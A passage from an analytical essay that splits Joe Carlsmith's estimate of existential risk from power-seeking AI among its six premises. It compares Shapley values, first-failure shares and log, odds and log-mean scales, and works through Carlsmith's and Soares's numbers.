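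Each first-failure share is also the probability that its premise was the first to fail, given that at least one failed. If someone in 2071 knows that at least one of the six premises turned out false but doesn't know which, then on the 2021 numbers they should assign 37% to APS systems never having become affordable and 33% to Alignment difficulty having been the first to fail. The Shapley share for Timelines, 15.3%, can't be used as a probability in this way.

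Being certain of Timelines would add much less risk than its 35.0 points. Setting it to 100% raises the product by only 2.8 points, to 7.9%, because most of the 35 points move to later premises, which could still fail. The figure for Alignment difficulty, for instance, rises from 31.2 to 48.0.

### What averaging over orders gains and loses

Unlike the Shapley value, the first-failure division depends heavily on the order of the premises. If Carlsmith's six numbers are applied from the bottom of the list to the top, Disempowerment accounts for 57 points and Timelines for 2.8. If the order were just a matter of presentation, this would be a good reason to average over the possible orders.

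The drawback is that a premise's amount is no longer the probability of an event. The average for Alignment difficulty includes orders in which only Disempowerment has changed before it. In those orders, changing Alignment difficulty lowers the product from 40% to 16%. Neither number is the probability of an event in Carlsmith's forecast, because his 40% for Disempowerment assumes that a trillion dollars of damage has already happened, and he gives no probability for it without that assumption.

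There would be such an event if the premises were independent. Dehez shows that in a probability game, the Shapley value splits the probability that exactly a given set of players succeeds equally among those players. With just Timelines and Incentives, whose doubts are 35% and 20%, independence would make the probability that both are false 7%. The Shapley value gives each premise half of that, while the first-failure division gives all of it to Timelines. With all six premises, the 28.0 points for Alignment difficulty would be the probability that it is the first false premise found by someone who checks them in random order.

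That reading doesn't apply here because it requires independent premises, and Carlsmith's are connected. Some of them make sense only in order. If AI never disempowers anyone, there is no disempowerment to assess as an existential catastrophe. Dehez calls the assumption of independence a clear limitation of his setting.

Choosing between the two divisions means choosing how much weight to give each order of the premises. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes a family of divisions that average over orders with different weights. In this family, the Shapley value weights all orders equally, and the first-failure division puts all the weight on one order. *Cooperative product games* (Dehez, 2023) calls the single-order amounts natural when the order in which players act matters, and the Shapley value natural when all the orders count.

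Machine-learning researchers have argued for unequal weights when they know something about causes. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes, as one option, averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) mentions theories that people mostly blame the root cause of a chain of events. It says unequal weights may be better where the order in time is clear, but that equal weights are much less sensitive to mistakes in the model.

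Carlsmith's list is only partly such a chain. A trillion dollars of damage has to come before AI takes over, and AI has to take over before the takeover can count as a catastrophe. But the first three premises have no obvious order in time, since people might badly want APS systems for decades before anyone can build them. One compromise is to average over the six possible orders of the first three premises and leave the last three in place. Timelines then gets 22.4 points, Incentives 11.9 and Alignment difficulty 44.9, while the last three keep their first-failure amounts. Alignment difficulty's share is 47% of the total, larger than in either of the other divisions.

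The compromise still uses Carlsmith's numbers in orders he didn't write them for. To put Incentives ahead of Timelines, he would have to estimate how likely strong incentives are whether or not the systems are possible, and then how likely the systems are given the incentives. With those numbers, the first-failure division would again consist of probabilities of real events, though different events from the ones in the table. Merging two neighbouring premises also adds their first-failure probabilities and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas it can change the Shapley value of every premise.

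## What are the shares on the log-probability scale?

Anyone who measures the change in logarithms can skip the question of order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₆

Changing premise i from 100% to pᵢ lowers the log-probability by −ln pᵢ, whichever premises have changed before it. Its Shapley value, the average contribution over all 720 orders, is therefore also −ln pᵢ. With Carlsmith's numbers, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment each account for 30.9% of the total reduction, Timelines and High-impact failures for 14.5% each, Incentives for 7.5% and Catastrophe for 1.7%.

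### Counting halvings

Dividing natural logarithms by ln 2, or 0.693, converts them to halvings, which are easier to grasp. A fall from 100% to 50% is one halving, and a fall from 100% to 25% is two. Carlsmith's 5.14% is about 4.3 halvings below 100%.

| Premise | Probability | −ln p | Halvings | Log share | Share on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.916 | 1.32 | 30.9% | 29.5% |
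| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.916 | 1.32 | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| Timelines | 65% | 0.431 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 0.431 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 0.223 | 0.32 | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 0.051 | 0.07 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| All six | 5.14% | 2.969 | 4.28 | 100% | 100% |

The log shares are a little more spread out than the shares on the probability scale, but no premise's share differs by more than 1.5 points. The choice of scale therefore makes little practical difference for this estimate.

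Measuring in halvings removes the overlap between premises. In percentage points, the Shapley value has to split the seven points that either Timelines or Incentives could have removed alone. In halvings, Timelines contributes 0.62 and Incentives 0.32, and their sum, 0.94, is exactly the number of halvings from 100% to 52%. The premise that changes second gets full credit because its effect is measured relative to the probability left when it changes.

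For the same reason, the Shapley value and Carlsmith's order give the same division. In his order, Alignment difficulty accounts for 31.2 percentage points and Disempowerment for 8.1, but each multiplies the running product by 0.4, so each accounts for 1.32 halvings. Merging two neighbouring premises adds their halvings.

Halvings also measure how much the probability of the conclusion rises as somebody learns, in order, that each premise is true. Learning that Disempowerment is true, when the earlier premises are already known, raises that probability from 38% to 95%, a factor of 2.5. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 100% and leaving the other numbers alone raises the product by the same factor. Information theorists would call Disempowerment's 1.32 halvings 1.32 bits, the amount of information gained by learning that the premise is true.

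On the log scale, the shares still depend on the choice of starting values. Each premise's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its estimated probability to its starting value. If every premise starts from 50%, Catastrophe again gets 54% of the change, while Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment get minus 19% each.

### Why only the logarithm does this

The logarithm is, up to a change of units, the only continuous, increasing scale on which a premise's contribution never depends on the other premises.

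Let f be such a scale, which gives a probability P the value f(P). Suppose the premises changed so far have brought the product down to q. Changing another premise from 100% to p then takes the product from q to pq, so that premise contributes f(q) − f(pq). If this contribution never depends on the other premises, it must equal what the premise contributes when it changes first, which is c(p) = f(1) − f(p).

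Now take two premises, at p and q. Together they bring the product from 100% to pq, so their joint contribution is c(pq). It is also the sum of their separate contributions:

c(pq) = c(p) + c(q)

This equation determines everything else. Let k be the contribution of a premise at 50%. Two such premises multiply to 25%, so a single premise at 25% must contribute 2k. A premise at 70.7% must contribute k/2, because two of them multiply to 50%. In general, n premises at (½)^(m/n) multiply to (½)^m, so each must contribute (m/n) × k. Probabilities of this form, with m and n whole numbers, lie as close as anyone likes to every probability above zero. Since f is continuous, it can't jump in the gaps between them. So c(p) is k times the number of halvings from 100% to p, and

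f(P) = f(1) + k × log₂ P

The constant f(1) only moves the zero of the scale and k only sets the size of its unit. Neither affects the shares.

The proof depends on the estimate being a pure product. If we add Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for scenarios outside the list, the logarithm of the probability is no longer a sum over the premises, and their order matters again.

### Is that a reason to use logarithms?

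Anyone who needs contributions that don't depend on the order of the premises has a reason to use the log-probability scale. Two people who want to discuss Disempowerment without first agreeing about Timelines might need such contributions. Someone content to average over the orders doesn't need a scale on which every order gives the same contributions.

Uniqueness theorems can't settle which scale to use, because the probability scale has one too. A product is a multilinear function, which means it changes linearly when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that only one method satisfies five conditions for such functions. On a product of probabilities, that method gives the ordinary Shapley values in percentage points. Shapley's axioms don't favour either scale, and neither does the alternative set in *Mathematically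 rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), which applies to any game in which the empty set is worth zero.

The proof contains no argument that equal ratios matter equally. On the log scale, a fall from 100% to 50% counts the same as a fall from 2% to 1%. This is wrong for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. The expected loss is the size of the loss times its probability, so the first fall reduces it by fifty times as much as the second.

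Some people do have reason to care about ratios. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, want to reward people who contribute data to a shared model. They argue that doubling a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% can matter more than raising a strong model's from 90% to 92%, and that an additive measure would favour the second improvement. In fact it would favour the first, which is a gain of ten points rather than two. An improvement from 1% to 2% would have been a correct example, because it is smaller than the one from 90% to 92% in percentage points but much larger as a ratio.

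Forecasting also offers a reason to use ratios. The logarithmic scoring rule grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. If all six of Carlsmith's premises came true, his 5.14% would score 4.28 halvings worse than a forecast of 100%, and the log shares would divide that penalty among the six numbers. But if the catastrophe doesn't happen, the score depends on the other 94.86%, and a forecaster who had said 1% would do barely better than one who had said 2%. So the log shares apply to the case in which the catastrophe happens, which Carlsmith thinks is unlikely.

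### Multiplicative Shapley values

Several authors have built the logarithm into the Shapley value itself. *X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) explains a model's prediction as a baseline multiplied by one factor for each input. In one example, a model of Boston house prices makes a prediction that is 0.91 times the baseline. The factor is 0.91 for the input measuring the neighbourhood's poorer residents and 1.02 for the age of the houses, and the remaining factors nearly cancel out.

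To find an input's factor, they take the logarithm of the model's output for every set of inputs, calculate the ordinary Shapley value, and exponentiate the result. The factor is the geometric mean, over all orders of adding the inputs, of the ratio by which the input changes the output. They show that this is the only rule that meets two conditions. The factors and the baseline must multiply to the prediction, and leaving out one input must change a second input's factor by the same ratio as leaving out the second changes the first's. The outputs must all be positive because the method takes their logarithms.

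In Carlsmith's product, each premise's multiplicative Shapley value is just its probability, so Timelines gets a factor of 0.65 and Incentives a factor of 0.8. This result is correct but adds no new information. The method is useful for models whose inputs interact in more complicated ways.

Bouneder and colleagues credit the theory to Ortmann's *A cooperative value in a multiplicative model* (2013), which measures what a group of players can achieve as a multiple of a standard base and applies the result to insurance pricing. According to de Boer and Rodrigues's *Decomposition analysis* (2019), Siegel published the formula in 1945, eight years before Shapley's paper, to split the change in an economic total among any number of factors.

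The rule in *The proportional value for positive cooperative games* (Ortmann, 2000) sounds similar but gives different results. It also requires ratios to be preserved, but the players' amounts add up to the total instead of multiplying to it. For two players, it splits the total in proportion to what each could get alone. Timelines and Incentives would therefore divide their 48 points in the ratio of 35 to 20, getting 30.5 and 17.5, whereas the Shapley value gives them 31.5 and 16.5.

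Filter and colleagues propose the other rule, which averages percentage changes without taking logarithms. For a premise that falls from 100%, the average is the doubt about it, which doesn't depend on order either. This isn't a counterexample to the uniqueness proof, because the doubts aren't contributions to any total change. Carlsmith's six doubts add up to 215%, but the product falls by only 94.86%.

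Percentage changes also depend on whether the premises are lowered or raised. Lowering Disempowerment from 100% to 40% is a 60% decrease, but raising it back to 100% is a 150% increase. Dividing each premise's percentage change by the sum of all six changes gives Disempowerment a share of 27.9% when the premises are lowered and 34.3% when they are raised. Its log share is 30.9% in both cases.

### Translating halvings back into percentage points

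Energy economists use the log-mean Divisia method, or LMDI, to keep the log shares while stating them in the original units. It is their most common tool for working out how much of the change in a country's carbon emissions between two years came from cleaner production, how much from a bigger economy, and so on. They write emissions as a product of such factors, added up over the sectors of the economy. The International Energy Agency uses LMDI (Lapillonne, Pollier and Sudries, 2017, *Comparison of Odyssee methodology for the decomposition of energy consumption variation*).

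The method uses the logarithmic mean of two positive numbers, which de Boer and Rodrigues define as

L(a, b) = (a − b) / ln(a/b)

The logarithmic mean of two numbers is their difference divided by the difference between their natural logarithms. Carlsmith's product falls from 1 to 0.05138, so the logarithmic mean is 0.9486 / 2.969 = 0.3196. Multiplying a premise's −ln p by 0.3196 gives its contribution on the probability scale. For Alignment difficulty, that is 0.916 × 0.3196 = 0.293, or 29.3 percentage points. A premise that halves the product contributes 22.1 points.

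| Premise | Log-mean method, in points | Shapley value, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 29.3 | 28.0 |
| Disempowerment | 29.3 | 28.0 |
| Timelines | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| High-impact failures | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Incentives | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| All six | 94.86 | 94.86 |

The two columns are close, and energy economists have found the same with real data. One study averaged over all 24 orders to divide the changes in labour costs in 214 Dutch sectors among four factors. De Boer and Rodrigues report that the log-mean method came very close to those averages.

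The remaining difference comes from the path each premise is assumed to take from 100% to its estimate. Suppose all six premises fall together, and each is credited at every moment with its part of the resulting fall in the product. If each premise falls in a straight line, the credits add up to the ordinary Shapley values. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, use straight-line changes of this kind to explain movements in business statistics. If each premise instead falls at a constant percentage rate, the credits add up to the log-mean amounts. Halfway through the period, Disempowerment has reached 70% in the first case and 63% in the second, and the product has reached 29% and 23%. Nothing in Carlsmith's argument favours either path, since forecasters don't move gradually from certainty to 5%.

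Unlike the halvings, the log-mean points depend on the other premises. If Carlsmith were certain of Disempowerment, Alignment difficulty would still contribute 1.32 halvings, but its contribution in points would rise from 29.3 to 38.9 because each halving would be worth more points. The uniqueness proof implies that no method could avoid this dependence, since percentage points are not a logarithmic scale.

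de Boer and Rodrigues also list a technical flaw. The log-mean method isn't monotonic, so a larger change in a factor can earn it a smaller contribution. This can't happen when all premises start from 100%, but it can when some rise and others fall. Suppose that one premise rises from 5% to 100% while a second falls from 100% to 20%. The second premise's contribution is −17.4 points. If it falls to 5% instead, its contribution is only −15.0 points, though it has fallen further. The Shapley values for the two cases are −42.0 and −49.9 points, which are at least in the right order. The economists think that the flaw is unlikely to matter in practice, and it would take very large disagreements between forecasters to produce it.

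### What happens near zero

The more serious problem with logarithms is that ln 0 is minus infinity, so a premise at 0% has no finite contribution. A premise close to 0% can have a share of almost 100%. The table shows how the shares change as the probability of Disempowerment falls and the other five premises keep Carlsmith's probabilities.

| Disempowerment | Product | Halvings from Disempowerment | Its log share | Its share on the probability scale |
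|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.14% | 1.3 | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| 10% | 1.28% | 3.3 | 52.9% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 6.6 | 69.2% | 46.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.013% | 10.0 | 77.1% | 46.6% |
| One in a million | 0.000013% | 19.9 | 87.1% | 46.7% |
| 0% | 0% | infinite | undefined | 46.7% |

As the probability of Disempowerment falls toward zero, its share on the probability scale levels off at 46.7%. Even a premise that is certainly false can remove only the probability that remains when its turn comes, which averages 46.7%. The log share of Disempowerment keeps rising, by 18 points as the premise's probability falls from 1% to one in a million, although the product changes by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

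That makes the log shares depend heavily on the numbers people are worst at estimating. Hardly anyone can tell whether a very unlikely premise deserves 0.1% or 0.001%, and the choice makes almost no difference on the probability scale. On the log scale, choosing 0.001% adds 6.6 halvings, more than Carlsmith's six premises contribute together. People do give estimates this low, as Thorstad did when he gave one of Carlsmith's premises 0.1%.

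Energy economists often run into zeros, for instance when a country uses a fuel for the first time. They usually replace the zero with a tiny positive number. de Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, points out that methods that average over orders, like the Shapley value, can handle zeros directly.

The remedy works fairly well for a single zero. As the substitute gets smaller, the log-mean amount for that premise approaches 100 points and the amounts for the others approach zero. A forecaster could defend this by saying that one false premise is enough to make the argument fail. But his doubts about the other five premises then count for almost nothing, even though some of those doubts might have been enough on their own.

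Replacing 0% with a tiny probability doesn't work when the forecaster gives two premises 0%, because their relative shares then depend entirely on the substitutes he picks. If he replaces both zeros with one in a million, the two premises get equal shares. If he uses one in a million for the first and one in a trillion for the second, the second gets twice the share of the first, even though he gave both premises the same probability.

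## What are the shares on the odds scale, and does the scale change the ranking?

If all six premises are certain, the odds and log-odds of the conclusion are infinite. The drop from there to Carlsmith's 5.14% is therefore infinite on both scales and can't be divided into shares.

Starting just below certainty doesn't help much. If every premise starts at 99.99%, the odds for the conclusion start at about 1,666 to 1. When Catastrophe, the premise Carlsmith doubts least, changes first, the odds fall to 19 to 1, a drop that makes up 99% of the total fall. Any other premise would cause an even larger drop if it changed first. Each premise goes first in one sixth of the orders, so every share is between 16% and 17%, almost regardless of Carlsmith's numbers. The closer the start is to 100%, the closer all the shares are to one sixth. Log-odds shares also approach one sixth, but more slowly.

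### Odds against give the probability shares

The odds against the conclusion rise by a finite amount, from 0 at a probability of 100% to about 18.5. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment each contribute 5.45 (29.5%) to this rise, Timelines and High-impact failures each contribute 2.83 (15.3%), Incentives contributes 1.53 (8.3%) and Catastrophe 0.36 (2.0%). These shares are exactly the same as on the probability scale.

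The earlier example, in which Timelines and Incentives alone bring the product down to 52%, shows why.

| Order of the changes | Timelines: fall in probability | Timelines: rise in odds against | Incentives: fall in probability | Incentives: rise in odds against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines, then Incentives | 35 points | 0.538 | 13 points | 0.385 |
| Incentives, then Timelines | 28 points | 0.673 | 20 points | 0.250 |

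Each premise's rise in the odds against equals its fall in probability in the other row, divided by 52. For Timelines, the rises are 28/52 = 0.538 and 35/52 = 0.673. Apart from the division by 52, changing the scale only swaps the two orders, and the Shapley value averages over both, so each premise's proportional share is the same on either scale.

The proof for any number of premises takes only a few lines. Let P(S) be the product when the premises in a set S have changed, and P(S′) the product when all the other premises have changed instead. Between them, these two products contain every premise once at its starting value and once at its estimate. If A is the starting product and B the final one, then

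P(S) × P(S′) = A × B, so 1/P(S) = P(S′)/(A × B)

The odds against are 1/P − 1. Suppose premise i changes after the premises in S, and let R be the premises that have yet to change. The odds against then rise by

[P(R) − P(R and i)] / (A × B)

The bracketed term is the fall in probability that premise i causes when the premises in R change before it, as they do in the reverse order. Reversing all 720 orders gives the same set of 720 orders, so averaging over them gives the ordinary Shapley value divided by A × B. This divisor is the same for every premise, so it cancels out of the shares. Starting from 100%, A is 1 and B is 0.0514, so the 0.280 for Alignment difficulty becomes 0.280/0.0514 = 5.45.

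Two games are duals if a group's worth in one is what all the players together would lose in the other if that group left. A game and its dual have the same Shapley values. Here the odds-against game is the dual of the probability game, apart from the constant divisor. Wei and Wei prove this for a start from 100% and use it to reproduce an example of Dehez's with factors of 2, 4 and 6, which correspond to premises with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6. The odds against their product are 47 to 1, and the Shapley values are 10, 17 and 20. On the probability scale, the values are 10/48, 17/48 and 20/48. Wei and Wei describe a network of independent devices, but their proof uses only the multiplication, so it also holds for dependent premises.

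### From Carlsmith's numbers to Soares's

Dividing the odds for the conclusion, or the log-odds, among the premises requires comparing two estimates that both leave the conclusion uncertain. Carlsmith's estimate can be compared with one from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares gave his own numbers for the three-premise version of the argument, which Carlsmith had written as a cross-check on the longer one.

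| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| Alignment difficulty | 35% | 95% | 2.71 |
| Takeover | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| Product | 4.55% | 76.7% | 16.9 |

"Takeover" here means that deployed, misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. It covers the last three premises of the longer version. Soares called his numbers quick and dirty and thought them a bit low, partly because he distrusts arguments in this form.

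Banks have a similar problem when two runs of the same loss forecast give different results. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the gap among the inputs. With three inputs, as here, there are only eight combinations to calculate.

| Premises at Soares's number | Product | Odds for | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.55% | 0.048 | −3.04 |
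| Timelines | 5.95% | 0.063 | −2.76 |
| Alignment difficulty | 12.35% | 0.141 | −1.96 |
| Takeover | 21.61% | 0.276 | −1.29 |
| Timelines and Alignment difficulty | 16.15% | 0.193 | −1.65 |
| Timelines and Takeover | 28.26% | 0.394 | −0.93 |
| Alignment difficulty and Takeover | 58.66% | 1.419 | 0.35 |
| All three | 76.71% | 3.294 | 1.19 |

A premise changes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it changes second, half the time after one of the other premises and half the time after the other. On the odds scale, Timelines adds 0.016 if it changes first, 0.052 after Alignment difficulty, 0.118 after Takeover, and 1.875 if it changes last. Its Shapley value is

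0.016/3 + 0.052/6 + 0.118/6 + 1.875/3 = 0.659

which is 20.3% of the total rise of 3.246. The same calculation for the other premises and scales gives these shares:

| Scale | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11.4% | 36.9% | 51.7% |
| Odds against | 11.4% | 36.9% | 51.7% |
| Log-probability | 9.5% | 35.3% | 55.2% |
| Log-odds | 11.5% | 36.1% | 52.4% |
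| Odds for | 20.3% | 37.3% | 42.4% |

Takeover accounts for more than half of the difference on every scale except odds-for, where Timelines' share is nearly double its share on the probability scale.

Odds grow steeply at high probabilities, so changes made late, when the product is already high, count for much more on the odds scale. When Timelines changes last, it raises the product from 58.7% to 76.7%. That 18-point rise is 25% of the total difference in probability but 58% of the total difference in odds.

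The other two premises also account for more of the difference in odds when they change last, but the increase is smaller because they already accounted for most of the difference in probability. Alignment difficulty goes from 67% to 89%, and Takeover from 84% to 96%. At high odds, leaving out any one of the three premises undoes most of the rise, which brings the shares closer to a third each. The nearly equal shares from a start of 99.99% are an extreme case of the same effect.

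None of this happens when the same odds are expressed as odds against. These fall from about 21 to 0.3, and the early changes now make the largest differences. By the duality result, the shares are exactly those on the probability scale. "Measured in odds" is therefore ambiguous, and anyone who reports such shares has to say whether they mean odds for or odds against.

When an event is unlikely, its odds are almost the same as its probability. Suppose Carlsmith and Soares had put Timelines at 6.5% and 8.5%, a tenth of their actual numbers. All eight products would be a tenth as large, and the highest would be 7.7%. The shares on the probability scale would stay the same, and those on the odds scale would become 11.7%, 37.0% and 51.2%, each within half a point of the corresponding probability share. The two scales give very different shares only when at least one forecaster thinks catastrophe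 fairly likely.

The log-odds shares are close to the probability shares here, partly by luck. Log-odds are ln P − ln(1 − P), so by Shapley's fourth axiom each contribution is the sum of two parts. One part comes from the rise in the log-probability of catastrophe, which makes up two thirds of the total change. The other comes from the fall in the log-probability of no catastrophe, which would give shares of 15.5%, 37.5% and 47.0% if divided alone. Combining those with the log-probability shares happens to give shares close to the probability shares.

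### The ranking stays the same

Takeover ranks first, Alignment difficulty second and Timelines last on all five scales, the same order as their ratios. The premises rank in the order of their ratios for any product of premises and any increasing scale, provided there is one fixed reference point and the scale is finite at every product used in the calculation.

Suppose premise i has a larger ratio than premise j. For any order of the changes, we can make a partner order by swapping i and j. We then compare i's contribution in the original order with j's in the partner.

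If i changes before j in the original order, then i's contribution in that order and j's contribution in the swapped order start from the same product, because the same premises have already changed. i's contribution ends at a higher product because i has the larger ratio. If i changes after j, the two contributions end at the same product, because i, j and the same other premises have all changed by then. But i's contribution starts from a lower product, because only the smaller of the two ratios has been applied. In both cases i covers a longer stretch of the scale, whatever its units, so it contributes more in every pair of orders and therefore more on average.

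Filter and colleagues use the same swap to prove a similar property of their ratio-based rule. Game theorists call the underlying relation desirability. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) defines it for games that a group either wins or loses: one player is at least as desirable as another if replacing the other with that player never turns a winning group into a losing one. Any two premises in a product can be compared this way, because the one with the larger ratio gives a higher product whichever other premises are in the group. In most games, the comparison between some pairs of players depends on who else is in the group, and a change of scale can then change the ranking.

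The sign of each premise's Shapley value is also the same on every increasing scale. A premise with a ratio above 1 raises the product in every order, so its value is positive. A ratio of 1 gives zero, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative value. The total change also keeps its sign on every increasing scale. If the product rises, the premise with the largest ratio gets the largest share. If the product falls, as it does when every premise starts from 100%, the premise with the smallest ratio gets the largest share. On a decreasing scale such as odds against, the contributions and the total both change sign, so the ranking of the shares stays the same.

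Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for scenarios outside the list doesn't change the ranking either, provided that it is the same for the reference point and the estimate, because the total risk still rises whenever the product does. Changing the reference point can change the ranking, because it changes the ratios.

### How far the scale can move the shares

The sizes of the shares can vary a lot within that fixed order. A scale that records only whether the product is above some threshold, such as the level of risk at which a government would act, shows the limits of this variation. For the contrast between Carlsmith and Soares, the threshold can go in any of the seven gaps between neighbouring products.

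| Threshold | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Takeover | Part of the rise in probability | Part of the rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% to 6.0% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 6.0% to 12.4% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| 12.4% to 16.2% | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 16.2% to 21.6% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 21.6% to 28.3% | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| 28.3% to 58.7% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 42.1% | 31.6% |
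| 58.7% to 76.7% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 25.0% | 57.8% |

If the threshold is 20%, Takeover gets all the credit, because Soares's number for Takeover alone passes it and his other two numbers together don't. If the threshold is 70%, all three of his numbers are needed to pass it, so each premise gets a third.

On any increasing scale, the shares are a weighted average of the seven rows, where each row's weight is the fraction of the scale's total rise that falls in its gap. The last row's weight is 25% on the probability scale and 58% on the odds scale, because odds rise more steeply as probability increases.

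The table therefore sets limits for every possible scale. Timelines accounts for at most a third of the difference between Carlsmith and Soares, and Takeover for at least a third, so no choice of scale can make Timelines the main disagreement.

### Why explanations of predictive models do change order

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain predictive models often find that features rank differently in log-odds than in probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports different rankings on the two scales and says this is expected because the relation between the scales is nonlinear. For a product of premises with a single reference point, nonlinearity alone is not enough to change the ranking. Explanations of predictive models, by contrast, usually average over many reference cases, or over many predictions as well.

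*How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a tutorial for SHAP, a software library that calculates Shapley explanations, uses an invented model whose log-odds go up by 1 if input A is above zero and by 100 if input B is above 1.5. The tutorial explains a case in which both inputs are zero by comparing it with 500 random cases. B has the larger effect in log-odds (−6, against −0.5 for A), but A has the larger effect in probability (−0.11, against −0.03 for B).

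B makes a difference in only 30 of the 500 comparisons, but in those it changes the log-odds by 100. The same change in probability can't exceed 0.5, because the model's lowest output is 50%. A makes a modest difference in about half of the comparisons. With any one of the 500 cases as the only reference point, B ranks at least as high as A on both scales whenever B makes a difference. The ranking reverses because B's share averages a few very large differences with many zeros.

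The ranking of premises can also depend on the scale when the reference point is a panel of forecasters. Suppose an estimate puts each of its two premises at 80%. Two of the three forecasters on the panel put the first premise at 40% and agree on the second, while the third agrees on the first but puts the second at 5%. On the probability scale, the first premise accounts for an average of 21 percentage points of the difference between the estimate and the forecasters' estimates, and the second accounts for 20. On the log-probability scale, the first accounts for an average of 0.67 doublings and the second for 1.33. The ranking reverses, although it would be the same on both scales for each forecaster separately.

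Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often Shapley values on the log-odds and probability scales disagree in a standard statistical model with two independent inputs. They simulated a million cases for each setting. With a moderate spread of inputs and an average log-odds of 1, the values had opposite signs in 10.7% of cases, and the most important input differed in 5.5%. When the spread was a hundredth as large, these figures fell to 0.23% and 0.11%.

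The signs can differ because the average probability depends on the uncertainty in the log-odds as well as on their mean. An input exactly at its mean contributes nothing in log-odds but can still contribute in probability, because learning its value removes some of the uncertainty, which raises the average probability if the prediction is already above 50%. A smaller spread weakens this effect because it leaves less uncertainty to remove and keeps all the cases on a short, nearly straight piece of the curve from log-odds to probability. Kumar and Chandran conclude that the scale should suit the use. A bank should explain probabilities if it wants to estimate its default rate, and the yes-or-no decision if it wants to explain a refusal.

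### Log-odds add up evidence, not premises

Machine-learning researchers often prefer log-odds because they are a natural unit of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a borrower whose credit-card record raises his probability of default from 10% to 20%. His odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the record adds ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 to the log-odds.

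If pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of those ratios add. A naive Bayes classifier assumes this kind of independence. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) uses the result that, in such a classifier, an input's Shapley value is its contribution to the log-odds minus that input's average contribution in the population. Each piece of evidence therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the order, just as each premise does to the log-probability.

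Log-odds also register evidence that barely moves a probability near 0% or 100%. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a model that reads hospital triage notes. In one note, two warning signs mean much the same thing. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. This is a good reason to use log-odds to find out what the model relied on.

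Overlapping evidence is harder to divide. If two entries in a credit file record the same missed payment, the one the bank reads first supplies all the information and the other adds none. Sudjianto and Burakov average each entry's contribution over the two orders, so each gets half. The total weight of evidence is the same in any order only if the bank calculates each entry's weight given the entries it has already read.

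Favourable evidence makes a hypothesis more likely, but adding a premise to an argument, however probable the premise is, can only make the conclusion less likely. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise a hypothesis from even odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If an argument has two independent premises, each with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, the probability that both are true is 64%, which is less than 2 to 1. So Carlsmith's 80% for Incentives isn't evidence for catastrophe in this sense, although it is well above 50%.

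For the same reason, changes to premises don't add up in log-odds. If a premise's probability goes up by a ratio r while the product is P, the odds for the conclusion are multiplied by

r × (1 − P)/(1 − rP)

The factor by which the odds change depends on P, and therefore on all the other premises. Moving Timelines from 65% to 85% multiplies the odds by 1.33 at Carlsmith's values for the other two premises and by 2.32 at Soares's. When P is small, the factor is close to r, so log-odds behave almost like log-probabilities, and the effects of changing each premise nearly add up.

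Learning that a premise is true is evidence for the conclusion. On Carlsmith's numbers, learning that Timelines is true multiplies the odds by 1.58. But the weights of evidence for all six premises add up to infinity. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by assuming that every probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, which is reasonable in credit scoring because no credit file makes default certain. In Carlsmith's argument, however, the six premises together are the conclusion, so anyone who learned them in order would get an infinite weight of evidence from the last, Catastrophe, which is the premise Carlsmith doubts least.

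## How much depends on how the argument is cut into premises?

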